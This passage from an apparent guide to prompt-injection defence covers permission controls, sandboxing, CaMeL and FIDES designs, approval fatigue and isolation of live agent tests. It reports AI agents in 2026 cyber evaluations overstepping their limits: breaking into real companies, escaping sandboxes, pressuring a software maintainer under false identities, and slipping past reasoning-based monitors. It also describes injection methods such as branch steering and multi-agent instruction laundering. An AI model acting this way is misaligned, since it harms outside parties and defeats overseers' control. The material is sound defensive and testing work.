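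Factors taken from the configuration also need checking. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal-research tools as free of invented answers because of how the tools were built, but a later evaluation found such answers in more than 17 percent of queries. Similarly, the factor for the no-sending setting is zero only if the assistant has no way to send data out, including through images in its summaries.

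A safety case sets out such reasoning for others to examine. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a common notation with separate elements for claims, evidence, context and assumptions, and a symbol for parts of the argument that still need work. There seems to be no published safety case specifically for prompt injection. For the no-sending setting, the central claim would be that no software can send the list out, and the firm can check this by inspection and testing. A case for unrestricted sending based on the laboratory score would need an assumption about how well future attackers write, and the 300 trials provide no evidence for that.

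### The strongest claim each result supports

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One leaked canary | The model can reveal a secret from its context under the test's conditions |
| No leaks in n trials, each with a new wording | For attacks produced in the same way, the leak rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence |
| No leaks in many repeats of m wordings | If wordings always work or never do, the share that work is below about 3/m (for ten wordings, 26% by the exact formula) |
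| An average over wordings the tester chose | One model or defence did better than another against these attacks, if the difference is larger than chance would explain |
| A high success rate for the best wording, confirmed in new trials | An attacker who has this wording can expect about that rate in the same set-up |
| A forecast from small per-query probabilities | A rough estimate of the risk from more queries of the same kind, if attackers don't adapt |
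| A successful attack with simulated tools | The model will write the harmful call in that set-up, so the real system needs a rule against it |
| A failed attack with simulated tools | The attack failed in that simulation, but it may still succeed with real tools |
| A successful live attack on the testers' own accounts | The attack can achieve its effect in that configuration and version |
| A tested rule that blocks every call of one kind | Injected text can't cause harm through those calls, whichever model the agent uses, as long as the rule holds |
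| A published vulnerability with no known victims | The attack was possible in that version; its frequency is unknown |
| A confirmed incident | At least one attacker caused a loss this way; the rate is unknown |

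## Setting the permissions of an agent that sends messages or changes data

An agent's permissions should limit the damage even if the model does exactly what an attacker wants. In the five-step chain, this means assuming that P(call | reach) is one and choosing rules that reduce a later factor to zero, or as close to zero as the agent's job allows. For the office assistant, the firm would list every call the harness can execute and work out what an attacker could do with each one by choosing its arguments.

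A low attack success rate can't replace rules that block certain tool calls, because it describes only how one model handled one set of attacks. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's guide for the security company Sophos, cites tests in which human attackers got past all 12 injection defences. A rule in the mail server stays in force when the vendor replaces the model or an attacker finds better wording, and the firm can check it by trying the forbidden call. The model's resistance to injection still matters for harms that no rule about calls can prevent, such as a false summary.

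Some controls, if the developers implemented them correctly, work no matter what the model writes, such as giving the agent a mail account that cannot send. Other controls only make successful attacks rarer, and the evidence for them is a measured rate. For example, a filter might catch 99 percent of injections in a test, but an attacker can keep looking for the other 1 percent.

### What a sandbox can't decide

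A sandbox limits what the agent's process can reach, while an authorisation boundary limits which of the actions within reach the agent may take, and for whom. The office assistant needs a connection to the mail provider, so its sandbox has to allow one. A customer list addressed to a stranger leaves over the same connection as a confirmation addressed to a customer, so a rule about files and network addresses can't block one without blocking the other. McKerchar warns that sandboxing gives no protection against misuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction for credentials, noting that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

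The firm needs both harness checks and a sandbox, because each can fail without the other. Suppose the harness checks the recipient of every email, but the agent can also run commands on the machine that stores the mail password. An injected instruction could make the agent read the password and contact the mail provider directly, bypassing the harness's check. The sandbox has to block that route. According to McKerchar, sandboxing is off by default in most agent software, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, and agents have escaped from sandboxes several times.

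### Credentials, destinations and arguments

The simplest control is a credential that expires quickly and has a narrow scope. The firm might issue the assistant a token that allows it to read one mailbox for 15 minutes. The mail provider rejects any other use of the token, and a stolen copy soon stops working. However, the firm has to run a service that issues and renews tokens. The control also does not prevent misuse within the scope while the token is valid, which is when most injections would act. Scopes can be coarse too, as permission to send email often covers every possible recipient.

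McKerchar recommends keeping the credential away from the model. A separate program adds it to each request and returns only the result, so the model has no secret to leak. But if the agent can choose the request's web address, an injected instruction can make the agent send the request, with the credential attached, to the attacker's server. To prevent this, he recommends a tool that lets the agent choose only a named operation and its parameters, while the program builds the request. This limits the agent to operations that someone has defined in advance, and a hijacked agent can still misuse the ones it is allowed to choose.

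The firm can also separate read and write permissions. The component that reads the mail gets a credential for looking up customer records, and only a second component can change them. An email then cannot make the first component edit the database, but the first component still has to pass details such as a customer's new address to the second. If it passes them as free text, that text can include the attacker's instruction. Using a form that contains only a customer number and an address means the attacker can at most supply false values. The firm then has to design a form for each kind of change and leave unusual requests to its staff.

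A destination allow-list guarantees that the first recipient is on the list. It stopped every leak in Rahman and Kim's experiment, but EchoLeak showed that a listed host may pass data on. The office assistant's customers are also on its list, and any of them may be the attacker. A rule that allows email to all customers lets the assistant send one customer's details to another. The list also needs constant upkeep, because a new customer gets no reply until somebody adds the address. McKerchar suggests tying each secret to the first destination where the agent uses it and blocking all others. This saves work, but if the attacker's call comes first, the attacker's address becomes the approved one.

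Some rules belong in the system that receives the call. The customer database could reject any change to a bank account number, any edit that touches more than one record, and any order above a certain quantity. Such a check covers every route into the database, including any that the harness developers overlooked. It can't recognise a value that is valid but false, such as a real street address where the customer doesn't live, but it can take account of who sent the email. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses using the DMARC standard. The database could therefore accept a change of address only if the authenticated sender matches the email address on record. This partly solves the problem of the customer who has moved, but an attacker who has taken over that customer's mailbox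 would still pass the check.

Staged writes give people time to notice a bad change. When an agent asks to change a customer's address, for example, the database stores the change as a proposal, notifies the customer at the old address, applies it a day later and keeps the previous value. No order goes to the new address until the change is applied. The delay will annoy some customers, and the control fails if nobody reads the notices. Staging is much less useful for email, because a delay helps only before the message is sent.

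McKerchar applies the same principle to the agent's own configuration. The agent may propose a new tool or a wider permission, but a person has to approve it before it takes effect. Otherwise, a single injection could let every later injection do more. He also advises firms to log each change to an agent's stored memory as a security event, because a poisoned entry returns in every later session.

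### Six design patterns

All these controls restrict individual calls. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) instead address how the agent is structured. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do.

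| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger a listed action by writing the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
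| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools; another reads untrusted text and has none | Change the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Inject through other content that remains in the context |

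Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three of these patterns for an email and calendar assistant: plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. Under plan-then-execute, if an employee asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan contains one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but they can change the content of the email.

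The protection comes from software that stops the agent from departing from its plan. Planning alone isn't enough, because in GrantBox 71 to 88 percent of attacks still succeeded against agents that planned all their steps first.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts in detail. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to update Ms Lee's postal address from her latest email and to send her a confirmation:

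1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address, updates the record and sends the confirmation to the email address on file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
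3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a postal address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a small Python function) uses the tags to allow or deny the call.

If Ms Lee's email contains an injection, it can't add a call to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before any model read the email. This property is called control-flow integrity. The injection can still make the quarantined model return a false address, so the policies in the fourth step have to protect the data. For example, a policy could deny any update that uses a value from an unauthenticated sender. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives such policies a mathematical basis. In its formal model of agents, changing data labeled untrusted can't affect any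 value that tests as trusted.

Nikolaou and colleagues observe that CaMeL evaluates a policy at each call, which makes it hard to express a rule about the whole task, such as "whoever opens an incident ticket must eventually close it". Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks such rules against the program before it runs. Its analysis of loops is conservative, so it may reject some safe programs.

The planning model also has to foresee every branch of the task, which is easy for Ms Lee's address but hard for "deal with the morning's mail", where the right actions depend on what the messages say. It is harder still for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo's tasks, and many branches never ran. The agents kept up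 to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack, which they call branch steering, that leaves the program intact. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers used no data policies, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. The same click might close a notice, delete a file or log the user in.

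### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether CaMeL's guarantee still holds when several protected agents work together. In their example, one agent coordinates an agent that reads a database and another that sends messages. The user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

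The first two agents correctly treated the database text as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever its caller writes as the user's own words, so its planning model read the attacker's instruction as part of the request and added the email to its program. The applicants' data went to the outsider even though every agent had followed its own rules.

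On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately. Despite that low rate, Peters-Gill and colleagues had already built an attack that worked against this design. Their extension of CaMeL passes instructions and untrusted data between agents in separate channels, and it lowered the rate to 0.0 percent. It also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

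A firm with a single office assistant can avoid this problem at first, but would face it if it later added a second agent for invoices and let the two exchange free text.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When a model or tool combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result z receives the join of their labels:

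**label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)**

When an agent combines two inputs, the join of their integrity labels is untrusted if either input is untrusted. The join of their confidentiality labels includes only the people who may read both inputs. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read the customer list, and Ben, Carla and a customer may read an email, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

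Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against two main policies. Under the first, the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make the call or the call's arguments. Under the second, the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An attacker could still trigger an email under the second policy, but the policy limits what the email can disclose. In the office assistant, it would stop the agent from sending one customer's details to another, which an allow-list of customers can't do.

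Under these rules, a simple agent can take no further consequential action once it reads one email from a stranger, because its whole context then counts as untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, much as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the FIDES planning model can inspect a variable, but the software then restricts its later calls. It can also query a quarantined model and accept only a yes or no, or a choice from a short list. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to contain an attacker's instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

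Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed without any attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Simple agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
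| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both protected agents. The hidden variables recovered some of the lost usefulness, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on those tasks to 68 percent. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside it.

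Many of the remaining failures were intended, because users in the banking tasks often asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. From the outside, this looks the same as an injection. Costa and colleagues class 44 percent of the banking tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5 percent of the workspace tasks. The office assistant answers unpredictable email, so its work is closer to the banking tasks. Costa and colleagues left the restricted answers out of this experiment, so the scores don't show how much those answers would help.

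Costa and colleagues reported no successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks after inspecting and removing three that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted. The outcomes they didn't count as successes include messages that the policies permit and attacks that only alter text, so an email could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. They also marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks use. A firm has no list of the fields that attackers will use, and if it wrongly marks a field as trusted, FIDES's formal guarantee doesn't cover attacks through that field. The guarantee also excludes what an observer can infer from the order or timing of the agent's calls.

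McKerchar found no mainstream agent software that had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, so a firm that buys its assistant probably has to rely on the simpler controls for now.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

A person can decide whether to approve tool calls that fixed rules can't cover. This suits rare, irreversible actions, such as sending an email to an unknown address. If approval requests are too frequent, people start to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

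Information-flow labels can reduce the number of approval requests, because only calls that fail a policy check need approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues measured this reduction on AgentDojo with o3-mini in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the policies so it can avoid violating them.

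| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only if a policy check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Earlier studies found that FIDES and CaMeL reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. Kolluri and colleagues object that those studies allowed the protected agents no human approvals, but compared them with unprotected agents that acted as if a person had approved everything they did. A firm that would otherwise have an employee approve every email would need fewer approvals with FIDES.

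The experiment measured how often the software would ask for approval. Kolluri and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that reviewers approve harmless calls and stop harmful ones. They cite older research on reviewer fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn about it, but neither group measured how often people approve an injected call. LivePI's test of its defence didn't measure this either, because it counted a call held for review as a stopped attack.

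Approval fatigue is likely when nearly all requests are harmless. If the office assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, its owner sees about 10,000 requests in a working year. If five of them come from attackers, an owner who approves everything without looking is right 99.95 percent of the time and has little reason to change. If approvals fell in the same proportion as with FIDES, from 48.2 to 18.8, she would see about 3,900 requests a year, and harmless ones would still outnumber attacks by nearly 800 to one.

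Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a whole email instead of each tool call that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, which would need one approval instead of ten. But if the reviewer overlooks a hostile line in the email, the approval covers that line too, and the software will then treat it as trusted.

The approval screen should show the recipient and the data from the tool call itself, because an injection can influence any description the model writes. McKerchar recommends tying each approval to a single request through a passkey, such as a fingerprint check on the employee's phone, so that the agent can't fake or reuse an approval. This confirms that a person approved the call, but she may not have read it.

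### The Rule of Two and its critics

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a quick way to identify agents that need the stricter controls. These agents combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to act or communicate in one session. Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of these properties to another. For example, an agent might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

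The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but the office assistant needs all three properties to do its job. McKerchar considers this typical, arguing that people want agents that read private data, understand outside content and act on it, and that firms abandon pilots that restrict them too far. Evoke Security (2025) objects that the rule limits what an agent can do, and that asking for human confirmation shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta concedes part of this, and adds that human supervision can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background.

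The rule also doesn't measure the extent of each property. An assistant that can open one customer's record and one that can export the whole database both count as having access to private data, although the possible losses are very different. An agent with only two properties can also still mislead its user, a risk Meta lists as outside the rule's scope. The rule is therefore a good way to decide whether a firm needs further controls, but not which ones.

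### Official advice

Writing for the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C also recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model and that limit what the system can do. He links his advice to ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard on AI security. He warns against filters that block known phrases, since attackers can endlessly reword an attack, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

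He also recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones. An attacker usually has to refine an attack, so a series of calls rejected by the authorisation rules may be the first sign of one. If the database rejects three attempts in one morning to change a supplier's bank details, somebody should read the emails that preceded them.

OWASP's view that the severity of a prompt injection depends on the model's agency supports the same approach. The hijacking experiments by CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), don't establish what permissions an agent should have.

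### Permissions for the office assistant

The table applies these controls to the office assistant. The guarantees in the third column hold only if the firm has implemented the rules correctly and the assistant has no other way to take the same action.

| Action | Rule outside the model | Guaranteed by construction | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise incoming email | Display plain text without images or links | The summary window sends nothing out | A false summary misleads the employee |
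| Look up a customer | Use a short-lived, read-only credential for one record per task | The assistant can't export the database in one task | An attacker repeats the request for many records |
| Reply to a customer | Send only to the address on record, using only that customer's data | No other customer's data leaves in the reply | Someone else controls the mailbox, or the reply makes a false promise |
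| Email a colleague | Use a list of internal addresses | The first recipient is a colleague | The colleague forwards the message or acts on it |
| Email anyone else | An employee approves the recipient and full text | Nothing leaves without an approval | The employee approves without reading |
| Change a customer's address | Require a matching, authenticated sender; notify the customer and wait a day | Other senders can't start the change | An attacker controls the mailbox and the customer misses the notice |
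| Change a supplier's bank details | Give the assistant no right to do so | The assistant can't make the change | An employee makes it after reading a false summary |
| Cancel an order | Mark the order as cancelled and keep its data for 30 days | The firm can restore the order's data | Nobody notices before the delivery date |
| Change its own tools, rules or memory | An employee reviews each proposed change | No change takes effect without an approval | The reviewer overlooks a harmful change |

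Most guarantees cover who receives data or which record changes, but few cover whether the content is true. The approval rows provide less protection than they appear to, because the software guarantees only that somebody approved the call.

Under these rules, the customer who has moved can still have her address changed without an employee's help if she writes from the email address the firm has on record. If she writes from a new email address, the assistant passes her request to an employee, who can call the phone number on file.

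## Isolating a test that uses real tools

A firm should test rules like these before relying on them. The most informative test gives the agent a mailbox that really sends email and a database it can really change, but this test can also do the most harm. If the mailbox can send to any address, a successful attack can email a stranger. Mock tools would prevent that, but the tester wouldn't learn whether the mail provider would have blocked the email. The tester has to give the agent enough privilege to make the result informative, while ensuring that its actions affect only the tester's own property.

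### Six stages

A tester can raise the privileges gradually. Each stage makes more of the five-step chain observable and needs stronger containment.

| Stage | What becomes observable | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Whether the model goes along with the attacker in prose | Invented secrets; replies displayed without links or images |
| Tools that only record | Whether the model writes the attacker's call | Tools that open no connection |
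| Simulation with a shared state | Whether it completes a series of calls, and whether the firm's rules stop them if the tester installs those rules | A sandbox as well, if the agent can run code |
| Real software on a closed network | Whether the real rules stop the call, and whether the installed software carries it out | No route out except to the model; machines that the tester deletes after each run |
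| Live services on owned accounts | Whether the call takes effect despite the provider's own filters and limits | All the requirements described below |
| Planted secrets in the production system | Whether the attack gets in at all, and whether staff notice in time | The normal rules, plus attacks that aim only at planted records and the tester's own addresses |

The last stage needs the most care because the assistant has access to real data as well as the planted secret, or canary. An attack that asks for "the latest emails" would take real ones, so the tester's text should ask only for the canary. To test for altered records, the firm can add an invented supplier that it never pays. The assistant could still change the wrong supplier's record, so somebody has to compare the whole database before and after the test. The employees who might notice the attack shouldn't know when it is coming,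 or they will appear more alert than they normally are.

Most attacks don't need to go past an early stage of testing, but a tester who advances only the successful ones will miss some that would succeed live. Suppose 20 of 300 attacks succeed in a simulation. The tester runs those 20 live, along with 40 chosen at random from the 280 that failed. If 12 of the 20 and 4 of the 40 succeed live, an estimated 12 + 280 × 4/40 = 40 of the 300 attacks would succeed live. Testing only the 20 would have found 12. The estimate is rough, since 4 in 40 is compatible with about 8 to 66 missed attacks, but Isbarov and colleagues' comparison on GitHub suggests that the number missed is unlikely to be zero.

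### How isolation failed in 2026

Several organisations that test AI professionally lost control of their tests in 2026, when agents went outside the cybersecurity exercises they had been set. None of these incidents was a prompt-injection attack on the agent, so they are evidence only about test isolation and don't show how often an agent obeys instructions in a stranger's email. American government guidance from October 2026 makes the same distinction. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance counts only uninstructed actions as control incidents and treats actions caused by an injection as instructed.

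In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the machines were online. In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Models attacked that company in four runs, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations when it published the report, and neither had noticed anything.

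Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, and said the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. After further experiments, it revised this explanation, concluding that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

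The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs in late July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its limits, and none included an instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring on the evaluation itself.

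Ten in 122 isn't a reliable rate per run, even for that exercise, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Deleting a virtual machine doesn't remove what an agent has posted elsewhere.

OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an environment that was supposed to be sealed, then reached the production systems of Hugging Face. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The count shows that the problem isn't confined to one company, but not how common it is, because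 it mixes training with evaluation and gives no number of runs.

A check before the run would have found the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It wouldn't have helped AISI, which knew the connection was open and needed to limit where it led. A tester needs a second barrier behind the first to guard against an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's agents found. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

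### Requirements for a live test

Outgoing network access should be blocked by default. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to allow only one connection, to the model, and to keep the key for it outside the test environment. An email test also needs a connection to the mail provider. The American guidance recommends sending such traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict allow-list. A network rule can't filter by recipient, so the tester also needs a rule at the provider that delivers mail only to the test's own addresses. These must include the attacker's address and every contact in the assistant's address book, so that a phishing message to all the employee's friends goes to the tester.

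Invented organisations need domain names that nobody else can own. Internet standards reserve names ending in .test, .example and .invalid for such purposes, so no real company can have a website there. If Anthropic's partner had used one, the agents would not have found a real company at the invented one's address. But ordinary mail can't reach reserved names, and a model may recognise them as a sign of a test. For a live test, the firm can instead register a plausible domain and keep it for as long as the attack texts exist.

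The attacker and the victim need separate accounts, and the attacker's account should have no more rights than an outsider would have, as GitInject's dropped attack showed. The victim's credentials should not give access to anything outside the test. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that the tester can revoke quickly. The money available to the agent needs a cap, as in LivePI's wallet. The model's fees also need one, because some attacks succeed merely by making the agent do extra work.

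Only complete records make it possible to find out afterwards what happened. They should include every proposed tool call with its arguments, the gateway's traffic, the mail provider's log and the state of the database before and after. The agent must not be able to edit them. TechRadar's contributor recommends relying on logs from the system that receives an action and treating the agent's own account as a claim. Anthropic's experience running new monitors over its incidents supports this. The monitors that looked for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning missed the case of the published software, because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A separate set of monitors, which can block actions during a run, caught the incidents reliably.

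A stop procedure has to cut off the agent's access, not just tell the agent to stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", which checks that a stopped agent can no longer reach any system, including when several agents work together. For the office assistant, the tester would revoke the mail and database credentials, close the gateway and end the process. The tester would also remove forwarding rules and scheduled messages, since these can still send mail after the assistant is shut down. The tester should also know whom to call at each provider, since AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left there.

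Before each run, a short script could check the office assistant's test in this order:

1. Try to reach an ordinary website and the firm's real database from the assistant's machine. Both attempts must fail.
2. Send an email from the assistant's account to an address the tester owns but has left off the list. The provider must refuse it.
3. Send one to the attacker's test address. It must arrive, or every attack will look like a failure.
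4. Carry out the user's task with no attack present. It must be possible.
5. Trigger the stop procedure and repeat the third step. The email must now fail. Then issue new credentials for the run.

The fourth check is a safety measure as well as a scientific one. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to finish a task when the intended target is offline, and two of its three July incidents began when a model couldn't reach its simulated target.

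Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model under test try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This makes sense for an assistant that can run commands, but is probably excessive for one that can only call a few mail and database tools. AISI likewise used frontier models in 2026 to search its own research platform for misconfigurations.

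### Instructions that change the result

Anthropic's new rules require every prompt to state what is in and out of scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If someone has misconfigured the network, "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to draw the wrong conclusions from what it sees, but "You should not access the internet" still applies.

This is good advice for a cybersecurity exercise, but in an injection test it changes the assistant being tested. An assistant with an extra instruction to email only certain addresses is not the one the firm will use. Cartagena and Teixeira's results suggest that the added instruction might prevent the call that the test is meant to count.

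Such sentences also don't reliably contain a model. When Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents, clues that the attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Claude Mythos 5 carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

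Injection tests are better run with the production prompt unchanged and the limits enforced outside the model. A tester who still wants the extra sentence in the prompt can first measure its effect with recording tools, where a forbidden call does no harm.

Monitoring can distort results in a similar way. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, then ends the task. The tester has to record the blocked call as an attempt, or a model that obeyed the attacker would count as one that resisted.

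### What strict isolation costs

Closing the network removes services that affect the outcome. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, as its hardest cyber exercise. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the network had no cloud identity service, no real users and no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI had to switch off a Windows protection because it didn't work well inside the virtual machines. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

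The missing staff and the disabled protection probably helped the attacker. The effect of the missing cloud services is harder to guess, because they would have added both defences and targets. The same uncertainty applies to an office assistant on a closed network. A local mail server has no spam filter trained on millions of mailboxes, which makes attacks look more successful, but it also lacks a real account's forgotten settings, which can make attacks worse. Running a few of the same attacks on live accounts is the only way to find out which omissions matter.

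Isolation can also show the agent that it is being tested, as a broken booking page did in the study by Singapore and Korea. These signs are difficult to hide. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put the OpenClaw assistant in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to conceal where it was running. The assistant still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Testers should also remove such traces because an injected instruction could make the agent leak them.

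Models can also make the opposite error, as Anthropic's did when they treated the real internet as a simulation. In a later simulated exercise modelled on these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. But in a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the models were right, so the replica can't show whether they would do the same to a real company.

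A firm can test its office assistant without solving this problem. It can make the mailbox look ordinary, use the production prompt and software, and put the containment where the assistant rarely encounters it, such as in the provider's delivery rule. Some attacks will still run into the containment, and the assistant may then work out why they were blocked.

### Configuration details to publish

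Zhu and Cai argue that a result applies to a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), not just to a model. M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority to the agent. Changing the available commands can change the outcome even when the model stays the same. Readers of an injection test also need to know about the attacker and the scoring.

| Part | Details that another tester or a buyer needs |
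|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting, limits on computation and turns, and whether the provider's safeguards were on |
| Harness | Software version, system prompt, tool descriptions, memory, and how it labels text from strangers |
| Environment | Which services were real, simulated or missing; which destinations were open; which protections were off; what the tester reset between runs |
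| User | The request, the credentials and their scope, and who could approve a call |
| Attacker | The account's rights, what the attacker knew, the number of attempts, and whether the attacks changed after failures |
| Scoring | The step of the chain that counts as success, the number of runs in which the model received the attack, and any runs left out |

Anthropic and AISI both ran their cyber evaluations with the usual safeguards off, so the behaviour they saw may not occur in the public product. Limits on computation matter because AISI found that raising them changed the capability it measured. Resetting the environment between runs matters because a later agent may find what an earlier one left behind, as happened in AISI's own incident.

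GitInject's developers ask for many of the same details in vulnerability reports, including the restrictions on the agent. A report on a contained test also has to separate the product's own restrictions from those the tester added. Suppose 100 attacks lead to 30 harmful calls, of which 18 are blocked by a delivery rule added for the test and 12 take effect. If the report gives only "12 percent", readers can't tell that anywhere from 12 to 30 calls might have taken effect in the real assistant, which doesn't have that rule.

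The tester can publish all this and still withhold the attack texts, so that attackers have to find their own working wording. The vendor needs the exact texts to fix the fault, and other researchers can ask for them. Most readers can judge whether the result applies to their own system from the type of attack, the place where the agent met it and the number of wordings.
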